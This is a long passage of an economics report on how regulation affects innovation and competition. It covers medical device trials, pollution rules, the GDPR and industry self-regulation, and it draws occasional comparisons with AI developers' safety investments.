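Grennan and Town estimate that longer trials would have increased the total benefit to EU patients, hospitals and manufacturers by 5% to 8%, and that US requirements were close to the best possible. In their article for LSE Business Review, they put the increase at 3% to 7% and estimate that Europe would have been 6.4% worse off if the United States had tested as little as Europe did, because European hospitals shared in the benefit of trials that manufacturers ran to enter the US market.

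### Liability can stop a supplier's customers

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, study a sudden increase in the legal risk for US companies that supplied polymers to makers of medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers didn't change significantly. The fall in implant innovation is a reason for caution about inferring from Rogers' results that courts can replace regulators with little loss of innovation.

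The harm therefore fell on firms further down the supply chain. One likely reason is that implant makers were a small part of the polymer market, so a supplier could avoid the risk by refusing to sell to them. An AI developer that faced lawsuits over a medical app could likewise refuse to sell to the team that built it and lose little revenue.

Lawsuits against one firm can also affect its rivals. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo find that after lawsuits over a type of device, both the defendants and other firms selling that type introduced fewer new products. They find no such decline in other types of device or in the firms' patenting. A pioneer's accident can therefore discourage the firms that follow it instead of leaving them a bigger market.

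### Who should pay to settle the rules?

A pioneer that helps a regulator write clear criteria early can shorten its review. Regulatory consultants told Stern that they often recommend this. At Stern's figures of $94 million and an 11.5% annual cost of capital, each month of delay costs about $0.9 million, so avoiding 6.1 months would be worth $5.5 million. Spending $4 million to work out the criteria would therefore be a good investment.

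If it cost $8 million, the pioneer would lose money by paying for it alone. But if one later firm also saved 6.1 months, the two would together save $11 million. Both could gain by sharing the cost, though the follower would gain more if the pioneer paid for all of it. This is an argument for public funding or shared industry standards, and for publishing guidelines before the first application instead of after the fifth.

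Some firms may already understand what they gain when a rival goes to market first. Stern's preliminary study of FDA advisory committees found that members with financial ties to industry were about 18% more likely to vote for a new device. The difference came from members who voted for a device made by a competitor of the firm they had ties with. They may have wanted the competitor's device to make approval easier for their own firm's product. But people who are optimistic about new devices might be more likely both to work with industry and to vote yes.

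Governments can also compensate pioneers with longer protection from competition. A patent's term starts when the firm applies for it, so a longer review leaves less protected time on the market. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices raise development effort for the EU market by about 13%. But patients and hospitals might have to pay higher prices for longer.

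### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most AI models need no approval before sale, so official review does not delay the first developer longer than the second. Governments can still intervene after release, as the US did with Fable 5.

The more important difference is that an AI developer can often skip a rival's voluntary safeguard altogether. By contrast, once the FDA has put the first medical device in a product code through full review, later devices in that code have to go through it too. A follower that saves 7.2 months on a 21.5-month review still waits more than 14. In AI, the careful firm's disadvantage can be the whole cost of the safeguard, so Stern's 34% is a poor guide to its size.

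AI developers that enter the market later can reuse a pioneer's safety work, for example by copying Anthropic's published classifier designs. This makes safety cheaper for them but doesn't require them to invest in it. Clear standards would also lower the cost, but unless safety is required or customers demand it, only developers that were already willing to pay for it would benefit.

A careful AI developer may also find it harder than a stent maker to win customers by testing. Cardiologists followed stent trials closely and could compare stents by how often patients needed another operation. Few buyers of AI models have such good evidence about the harms they care about. Rogers' finding that lighter rules can be safe mostly concerns products that had been in use for decades, so it offers little support for light rules on new AI systems.

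Medical AI products are closer to Stern's devices, because many of them need approval. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* applies Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unsettled rules to medical software in Europe, and finds that a lack of knowledge can keep firms, especially start-ups, out of the market. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that the US FDA's move from one-time approval to continuing oversight favours large, well-funded suppliers of medical AI. If so, a firm may have to keep paying for reviews long after its first approval, and a follower will save less by arriving second.

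## Has regulation made firms in other industries less competitive?

The FDA's requirements apply to every firm that sells a medical device in the United States, wherever it makes the device. Under pollution rules, by contrast, a factory that has to clean up its smoke may compete with one abroad that doesn't. Even when firms face the same rule, small ones can find the one-off costs harder to bear. A rule can therefore make firms less competitive with foreign rivals, and small firms less competitive with large ones. Environmental law provides much of the evidence on foreign rivals, and Europe's privacy law is a better place to look for effects on small firms.

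### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

Trade theory predicts that if two countries differ only in how strictly they regulate pollution, firms in the stricter country will lose sales and polluting production will gradually move to the laxer one. Economists call this the pollution haven hypothesis. But Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that well-designed environmental standards could prompt innovations that cover some or all of the cost of compliance, or even leave regulated firms better off than their foreign rivals.

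*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) distinguishes two versions of this "Porter hypothesis". The weak version is that well-designed regulation can lead firms to innovate. The strong version is that in many cases the innovation saves firms more than the rule costs them. The weak version can be true even if the strong one is false. If a rule costs a factory $1 million a year and leads it to invent a process that saves $300,000 a year, the factory has innovated but is still $700,000 a year worse off.

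Porter and van der Linde argue that regulation can prompt firms to make profitable changes that managers miss because they have limited attention and incomplete information. They cite Green Lights, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining. This shows that firms overlook savings, but because the programme was voluntary, it also suggests that advice can sometimes prompt these changes without regulation.

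Firms can also have a good reason to wait before adopting a cleaner technology. Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe a model in which a firm does best if another firm adopts the technology first and works out how to use it. If every firm waits, the old technology stays in place. A rule that makes them all switch can then raise productivity in the long run. In Choi and colleagues' model, developers who wait for each other's accidents have a similar problem.

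Porter and van der Linde's main evidence is a collection of cases. When regulators required Dow Chemical to close some wastewater ponds, the company spent $250,000 redesigning its process and saved $2.4 million a year. Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this was impossible, but the company switched to a reusable cleaning agent that improved the boards and lowered its costs.

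A strict rule at home can also prepare firms for foreign markets. Cummins developed cleaner diesel engines to comply with US rules, and these helped it win customers abroad. Porter and van der Linde accept that this works only if other countries adopt similar rules. For example, expertise in cleaning up abandoned waste sites does little to increase American exports if no other country requires such cleanup.

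They also argue that a strict rule can cost firms less than a lax one. A firm can often meet a lax rule by adding a filter to an old process, which is pure expense, but a strict rule may force it to redesign the process and find savings. This only works if the regulator sets the goal and lets firms choose the method.

Examples of firms that saved money by cutting pollution don't show how common such savings are. Porter and van der Linde cite a study of 181 waste-reduction measures at 29 chemical plants, of which only one raised net costs. But plants are more likely to carry out measures they expect to pay off, and these plants named waste disposal costs as a motive more often than regulation. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the economists Palmer, Oates and Portney replied that the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992 and recovered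 less than $2 billion through such savings.

Porter and van der Linde are more convincing when they argue that industries overestimate the cost of a rule before it takes effect. They cite a study of the pulp and paper industry in which compliance cost $4.00 to $5.50 per ton, against the industry's original estimate of $16.40. Anthropic's classifiers also became cheaper to run once its researchers had a reason to redesign them, though in both cases some cost remained.

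### What air-quality rules cost American factories

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, estimated what the US Clean Air Act cost manufacturers, using nearly 1.2 million annual factory records from 1972 to 1993. Each year, a county either met or failed the federal standard for each of four pollutants. If it failed, factories in the industries that emit the most of that pollutant faced tougher rules. A firm that wanted to open or expand such a factory had to reach the lowest achievable emissions regardless of cost, and get an existing source in the county to cut its emissions by more than the project would add.

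The researchers compared heavy emitters with cleaner factories in the same county, with factories in the same industry elsewhere, and with the same emitters in years when the county's status was different. Many counties failed partly because of the weather, which could bring in pollution from hundreds of miles away. This makes it less likely that a local boom or slump, rather than the rules, explains the results.

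Under the tougher rules, heavy emitters earned 2.6% less from the same labour, materials and equipment. A device that cleans a factory's exhaust counts as equipment but doesn't make anything the factory can sell.

The 2.6% is probably too low. For most industries the researchers could observe only revenue, and regulated factories could raise their prices, which hides some of the lost production. Across manufacturing, a 1% fall in productivity went with a price rise of about 0.35%, so the revenue figure captures only 65% of the real loss:

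2.6% ÷ 0.65 = 4.0%

The hardest-hit factories may also have closed and dropped out of the data. The tougher rules raised a factory's yearly chance of closing by 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of about 3.7%. With a correction for closures as well, the loss is 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, which was 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

A factory that makes 4.8% less from the same inputs pays about 5% more for each unit. In the first section's worked example, a 5% rise in costs cut the firm's profit from $40,000 to $37,000 even if every customer stayed. If the firm followed the average pattern in manufacturing, it would raise its price by about $1.75, bringing its profit to $38,750. Its customers would then pay more than half of the extra cost.

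The average hides large differences between industries. These figures are from before the corrections:

| Industry | Change in productivity under tougher rules |
|---|---|
| Organic chemicals | −17% |
| Metals other than iron and steel | −6.3% |
| Rubber | −2.4% |
| Pulp and paper | +2.5% |

The effects in the other industries were modest and not statistically significant. Organic chemicals lost about $9.2 billion of output a year, out of roughly $11 billion lost by all heavy emitters, calculated the same way. The carbon monoxide rules were associated with higher productivity in oil refining, but the sulphur dioxide rules cancelled out the gain.

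Most of the loss seems to have come soon after the rules tightened. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that almost all of it occurred in the first year. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Picker, 2013) reports that the effect of one year under the tougher rules was still detectable two years later. Both findings can be true if productivity fell quickly and recovered slowly.

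These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that strict rules usually pay for themselves. Porter and van der Linde could answer that the Clean Air Act was the wrong kind of strict rule, because the EPA generally told factories what equipment to install. That defence is fair, but it makes the strong version hard to test, since its supporters can blame any failure on a badly designed rule.

Greenstone and colleagues also compared American factories only with each other. Their study shows that the rules raised costs, but not that American factories lost business to foreign rivals.

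### Did production move abroad?

Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the research on trade and found that imports of polluting goods rise when rules at home become stricter, but usually not by much. In their earlier study of 42 countries, imports rose by 0.2% when the gap in energy prices between two trading partners widened by 10%. Differences in energy prices explained only 0.01% of the variation in trade. Branger, Quirion and Chevallier found little evidence that the European Union's carbon market, which makes heavy industry pay for its emissions, had increased imports of cement and steel.

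Levinson and Taylor reached a larger estimate by studying American industries from 1977 to 1986. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 1%, its net imports rose by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. Levinson later warned that this didn't prove the spending had caused the rise in imports.

The effects are small largely because the costs are small. In 2005 the average American factory spent 0.4% of its turnover on complying with environmental rules, and even paper mills, steelworks and refineries spent only about 1%. A firm is unlikely to give up a trained workforce, nearby customers and an expensive plant to save so little. The risk is greater in industries that use a lot of energy, can't pass on their costs and have little ability to develop better processes.

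Firms respond more when they don't have to go far. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report these results from studies of the United States:

| Possible move | Effect of stricter rules |
|---|---|
| Between counties in New York State | Strictly regulated counties attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants |
| Between states | No systematic effect on where new plants opened |
| From the United States to other countries | Multinationals with plants in strictly regulated counties increased their foreign output by 9% |

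A firm that moves to the next county can keep many of its workers, suppliers and customers. Moving to another state changes all of these, so a difference in pollution rules is less likely to determine where a firm locates. The 9% increase in foreign output could be small compared with what these firms made at home. Other studies found no sign that strict rules push firms abroad.

Product teams can usually switch AI developers more easily than a factory can move to the next county, so evidence from steel and cement probably understates how readily product teams would leave a developer.

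Regulation can hurt some workers badly even when their industry as a whole loses little. An earlier study by Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987, strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties. That was 3.4% of manufacturing jobs and less than 0.5% of all jobs, and some probably moved elsewhere in the country. But Walker found that the average worker in a newly regulated industry lost earnings worth 20% of their previous pay, mainly through unemployment.

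How a government uses the revenue from a rule also matters. British Columbia taxed carbon and returned the revenue to residents. Yamazaki estimated that this raised total employment by about 2% between 2007 and 2013. But at a tax of 10 Canadian dollars per tonne, employment fell by about 30% in basic chemicals and rose by 16% in health care.

### Does innovation make up the loss?

There is strong evidence that environmental regulation can spur innovation, which is the weak version of the Porter hypothesis. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that Europe's carbon market led the companies it covered to produce about 30% more low-carbon innovation than similar companies outside it.

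Some of this work replaces other innovation. Among carmakers, nearly all new patents for electric and other clean cars took the place of patents for combustion engines. This shift is good for the environment but does not make carmakers more inventive overall. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no such displacement, so whether it happens may depend on the industry or the policy.

The strong version has much less support. Dechezleprêtre and Sato conclude that innovation recovers part of the cost of regulation but generally not all of it. They also found no study testing whether firms in countries that regulate early gain a lasting advantage when other countries follow.

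There are exceptions. Oil refineries around Los Angeles became less productive when local air rules tightened, but after a few years they were more productive than other American refineries. Albrizio, Kozluk and Zipperer studied about 60,000 companies in 23 countries and found that the most productive gained from stricter policy while less productive ones lost. The effects on productivity growth faded within five years. The strong version may therefore hold for the best firms in an industry, which are most able to redesign what they do.

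*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was statistically insignificant, which can mean that the effect was small or that the researchers couldn't measure it precisely. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole states, regions or countries than in studies of factories, firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis.

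A country's average productivity can still rise when a rule makes every existing firm less productive. Suppose two factories use the same inputs, and one makes 100 units from them while the other makes 80. A rule cuts the output of each by 4.8%, to 95.2 and 76.2. The weaker factory closes, and its workers and materials go to a new one that is as good as the stronger factory. Average output per factory rises from 90 to 95.2. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes this kind of shift as one way environmental policy might affect productivity. It calls the evidence on the Porter hypothesis inconclusive.

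A government may care most about the higher average, but the owner of the weaker factory has still lost a business and so has good reason to oppose the rule.

### Europe's privacy law and new apps

The European Union enacted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), app developers had to ask permission before, for example, using personal data to target advertisements. They also had to let people see, correct and delete their data. The law applies to foreign firms if they offer services to people in the EU.

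Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimate that the GDPR lowers both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

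Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and argued that it probably overestimated how many apps left because of the GDPR. Without a control group, it is hard to separate the law's effect from the effects of anything else that happened in the app store at about the same time. Apps that collect no personal data might have served as a control, because their exits would show how many apps were disappearing for other reasons.

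The drop in new apps may matter more to consumers than the exits. Losing an app that hardly anyone uses does little harm, but nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed. If one new app in 1,000 becomes popular, a fall from 100,000 launches to 50,000 means 50 popular apps instead of 100. The loss would be smaller if the developers who gave up mostly had weak ideas or had planned to make money from data that users didn't want to share.

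### Why websites dropped small suppliers

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) provides more direct evidence on firm size. The study covered more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU users fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market's relative concentration rose by 17%. The increase came mostly from suppliers that use personal data, as one would expect if the law caused it.

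A large supplier can lose customers because of a law and still gain market share if its rivals lose more. If the law reduces one supplier's customers from 60 to 55 and its only rival's from 40 to 30, the larger supplier's share rises from 60% to about 65%.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept the larger suppliers because large firms have more resources for compliance and may also have better products. A website that cuts its suppliers from ten to eight will probably drop the two it needs least. Small suppliers could therefore have lost business even if compliance had cost them nothing.

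AI developers could face the same pressure. A product team that might be liable for an AI model's mistakes has a reason to choose a well-known developer, because that choice is easier to defend to a client or a court. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, newcomers benefit because they attract less scrutiny than established companies. That advantage would shrink if customers were held responsible for the newcomers' mistakes.

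The figures cover the first week, when many website owners were probably acting in haste. An owner could drop a supplier as a precaution and bring it back after checking that it complied, so the lasting change may have been smaller.

### Investment in young firms

New firms need investors as well as customers. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young European technology firms with investment in American ones. An announcement on PR Newswire reported results from an early version, in which the EU had 26.1% fewer deals per month and 33.8% less money per deal. If both estimates apply to the same market, total investment was about half of what it would otherwise have been:

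(1 − 0.261) × (1 − 0.338) ≈ 49%

The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found the strongest effects among newer firms, firms that rely on data and firms that sell to consumers. It found much weaker effects between the law's enactment in 2016 and the start of enforcement in 2018. Both patterns fit the explanation that the GDPR deterred investors.

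The size of the effect is less certain. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported the published result as a 36% drop compared with the rest of the world. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Chill*, investment was flat in the EU from 2017 to 2018 but grew by 50% in the United States and elsewhere. Flat investment ends up a third lower than investment that grows by 50%, so the "drop" is mostly growth that Europe missed. Anything else that made investors keener on American firms in 2018 would look like an effect of the GDPR. Wagman had also received support from Data Catalyst, a group that publicised the findings.

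Later work suggests that the law also changed how investors behave. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors became less likely to lead a group investing in a European firm or to invest in one on their own. A lead investor usually does much of the work of assessing a firm and arranging the deal, so a young firm that loses one can lose that help as well as the money.

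### The cost of using data

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones and found that the GDPR led the European firms to store 26% less data and process 15% less. They estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22% increase in the cost of data. This raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what firms spend.

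These estimates imply that data made up roughly 0.5% to 3% of production costs. If data made up 40%, a 22% increase in its cost would raise total costs by almost 9%, unless the firm could get by with less data. Data's share may be that high at an advertising company, but almost certainly isn't at a furniture maker. As with pollution rules, a small average loss is therefore consistent with large losses in a few industries, such as apps and web suppliers.

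The increase in the cost of data also excludes much of what hurts small firms most. In a presentation of the study, Jiménez Hernández cites industry estimates that compliance cost about €1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and more than €70 million for large organisations. At those amounts, a firm with €20 million in yearly revenue would spend 8.5% of it on compliance, and one with €20 billion would spend 0.35%. The estimates come from consultancies and a privacy industry survey, and firms that spend a lot on privacy may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true costs may well be lower. Even if both estimates were ten times too high, the small firm would still spend 24 times as large a share of its revenue.

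### Firms that avoid growing

Governments often exempt small firms from a rule to protect them, but this gives the firms a reason to stay small. In France, many labour regulations apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to study how regulation affects innovation. The data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to the think tank ITIF (2021).

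They found fewer innovating firms just below the threshold than expected. When demand for their products grew, these firms also increased their innovation less than other firms did. Larger markets normally encourage firms to innovate, because a better product will sell more. A firm with 49 employees has less to gain, because the extra sales might force it to hire a 50th.

Suppose that each new employee adds €5,000 to a firm's yearly profit, and that passing the threshold costs the firm €60,000 a year. A firm with 49 employees loses money if it grows to 55, because the six new employees bring in only €30,000. It breaks even at 61 employees. If it grows to 80, the 31 new employees bring in €155,000, which is well above the €60,000 cost.

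The example also shows why the type of innovation matters. The firm is better off without a small improvement that would take it to 55 employees, but a breakthrough that would take it to 80 could still be worthwhile. Aghion and colleagues found that the regulations reduced incremental innovation, which improves existing technology, but not radical innovation. They also found a shift towards technology that replaces workers, which lets a firm grow without hiring.

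In the working-paper version, Aghion and colleagues used a model to estimate that the regulations reduced innovation across the whole economy by about 5.4% and caused a loss to society equivalent to 2.2% of consumption. About four-fifths of that loss came from firms innovating less, and the rest came from having fewer firms and too many small ones. These estimates depend on the model much more than the findings near the threshold do.

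The study concerns labour law, but a safety rule with a size threshold would create the same incentive. For example, an AI developer might keep a model just below the size at which testing becomes compulsory. A threshold exempts small firms from the fixed costs of compliance, but they may then avoid growing. A government can reduce that problem by phasing in the requirements as firms grow. If the €60,000 cost in the earlier example rose in steps of €2,000 for each employee from the 50th to the 79th, each of those employees would still add €3,000 to profit.

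### Weighing the costs against the harm prevented

Most of these studies measure what a rule costs businesses, workers or customers and leave out the harm it prevents. Greenstone and colleagues' $21 billion estimate is a cost to manufacturers, and they suggest comparing it with other research on the benefits of cleaner air. Air pollution fell more in the strictly regulated counties than elsewhere. If society were willing to pay $7 million to prevent one early death, the rules would be worth $21 billion if they prevented 3,000 a year, even without counting illness or crop damage.

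Some of the drawbacks found in the GDPR studies are also signs that the law is working. It was meant to give people more control over their data, so a 26% fall in stored data may be partly a benefit, since deleted data can't leak. Websites that use fewer outside suppliers share their visitors' data less widely, and NBER reports that European apps became less intrusive. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law substantially reduced innovation, whatever the size of its privacy benefits. Their conclusion leaves open how much the added privacy is worth.

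Privacy is harder to value than clean air because researchers have no measure of it comparable to a count of early deaths. One approach is to work out how large the privacy benefit would have to be to justify the loss of apps. If the average user got €30 of benefit a year from apps before the law, losing a third of it would be a loss of €10. The law would be worth that loss to people who would pay at least €10 a year for the extra privacy, and many people might not pay that much.

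A rule can also be worth its cost and still be a poor choice. If one rule costs firms $21 billion and prevents $30 billion of harm, while another costs $10 billion and prevents $28 billion, both are worth their cost, but the first leaves society $9 billion better off and the second $18 billion. Letting firms choose their own methods, as Porter and van der Linde advise, can make a rule cheaper without making it profitable, so their advice is useful even if the strong version of their hypothesis is wrong.

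## What happened in industries that restrained themselves?

Voluntary restraint often begins after an accident damages the reputation of a whole industry. Chemical companies and nuclear utilities responded to such accidents through industry bodies, while Ford, Microsoft and the driverless taxi company Waymo acted alone. The cases differ in what the firms gave up, whether buyers could see the result, whether rivals did the same, and what happened to a firm that broke its promise.

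### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies that had nothing to do with it also lost the public's trust. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme and required its members to take part.

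Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes mostly told firms what to do but let them set their own targets. For example, one required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no members for poor performance in its first decade.

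King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories must send to the EPA, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

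Members polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. Membership gave a polluter some protection from critics and lawsuits, because outsiders couldn't easily tell which members had changed their practices and which had only signed up. The dirtiest firms had the most to gain from that protection, and nobody made them change to get it.

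The evidence that members did worse is not conclusive. The researchers found no significant effect when they looked only at how firms changed after joining or leaving. But few firms joined or left, so this test could easily have missed an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

Another problem is that firms choose whether to join, and if those that struggle to cut pollution are more likely to do so, members will compare badly with non-members even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by using information about a company's other plants. In an example from their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Dow Chemical might join because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey.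 That pressure wouldn't directly cause Dow to clean up a plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the plants they studied was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than three years of reductions. Their method assumes that a company can't use what it learns at one plant to clean up another more cheaply. They also found in the draft no average effect on pollution relative to plant size, so the evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

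The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, or about 15% from the same starting point. Some benefit is plausible because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and stops production, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

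In 2005 the association made certification by outside auditors compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. These results suggest that the lack of outside checks was not the programme's only weakness. One possible explanation is that an auditor can confirm that a company follows a code but can't hold it to targets the code doesn't contain.

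The American Chemistry Council now publishes its members' results. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their hazardous air pollutants rose by 2% as more facilities reported them. Without figures for similar non-members, these numbers don't show what the programme achieved.

The chemical industry did benefit from Responsible Care. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other chemical firms more after a major crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. Chemical companies had set out to protect a shared reputation, which they could do without cutting pollution faster than anyone else.

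### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. INPO's founding chairman said that each company was "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at any plant could affect them all. Utilities had good reason to believe this, since the Three Mile Island accident had lowered the market value of electric utilities in general.

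In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20 people, including staff on loan from other utilities. The team spent two weeks there, watched operators work in a simulator, and gave the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

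The utilities' shared insurer could see the grades and charged higher premiums to plants that did badly. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight. In practice, a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

INPO could also call on the government. From 1984 it repeatedly complained about safety at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors found workers asleep on the job. Its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. This authority took time to build. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by strengthening it.

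INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors it covered. Part of this safety spending pays for itself, because a plant that runs safely also tends to run without interruption. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). At the 2010 rate, preventing one such shutdown would cover a reactor's share of the budget for about ten years. The budget doesn't include what plants spend to fix the problems INPO finds.

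INPO's effect is harder to measure than Responsible Care's. American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns and radiation problems in the decades after 1979, but every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The government also regulated the plants closely throughout. King and Lenox add that regulation limited competition between utilities. A utility that spent more on safety therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to a careless rival.

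Even this system missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the top of the reactor. GAO, Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). Schaefer reported in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (2002) that INPO, in a leaked document, blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same. The NRC concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to review relevant experience properly.

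New companies are now testing whether INPO can keep the whole industry in its membership. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join, and many were years away from running a commercial plant. One company's adviser said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee small reactors.

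In March, the NRC announced changes that would cut its routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, citing the industry's strong safety record (NRC, 2026). If that record depends partly on INPO, and INPO's authority depends partly on the NRC, then the cuts could eventually weaken the industry's safety performance.

### Did safety fail to sell Fords?

Ford advertised its 1956 models with a campaign about surviving crashes. It made stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed hub standard, and it sold padded dashboards and seat belts as options. The belts cost $9, according to The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year. Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* quotes Henry Ford II's complaint about Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling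 cars." Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

But Chevrolet had outsold Ford the year before as well, by a wider margin.

| Cars built | 1955 models | 1956 models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet | 1.70 million | 1.57 million | −8% |
| Ford | 1.45 million | 1.41 million | −3% |

Ford's share of Ford and Chevrolet's combined output rose from 46% to 47%. It is possible but unlikely that the safety campaign drove away 5% of Ford's buyers. That would mean that, without the campaign, Ford would have built about 1.48 million cars, 2% more than in 1955, in a year when Chevrolet's output fell by 8%. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* concludes that Ford neither gained nor lost sales against Chevrolet, and that most buyers ignored the campaign.

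The figures don't show that safety sold cars either. Chevrolet also offered seat belts and a padded dashboard in 1956, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*, but hardly promoted them. The comparison is therefore mostly between two ways of advertising, and the cars also differed in styling and engines.

Demand for the belts is uncertain too. Curbside Classic says one in five 1956 Fords had them, while another estimate is one in seven. Ford's supplier apparently couldn't keep up with orders, so some buyers who wanted belts may not have got them. If even one buyer in seven paid extra for a device most Americans had never used, that could just as well have encouraged the industry.

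Ford dropped the safety advertising after a few months, though it kept the safety package beyond the first year. Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Seat Belts* lists several explanations, including a popular story that General Motors executives persuaded Ford to stop. Nothing obliged Ford to continue, so a disappointing sales year was enough to end the campaign, whether or not the focus on safety had hurt sales.

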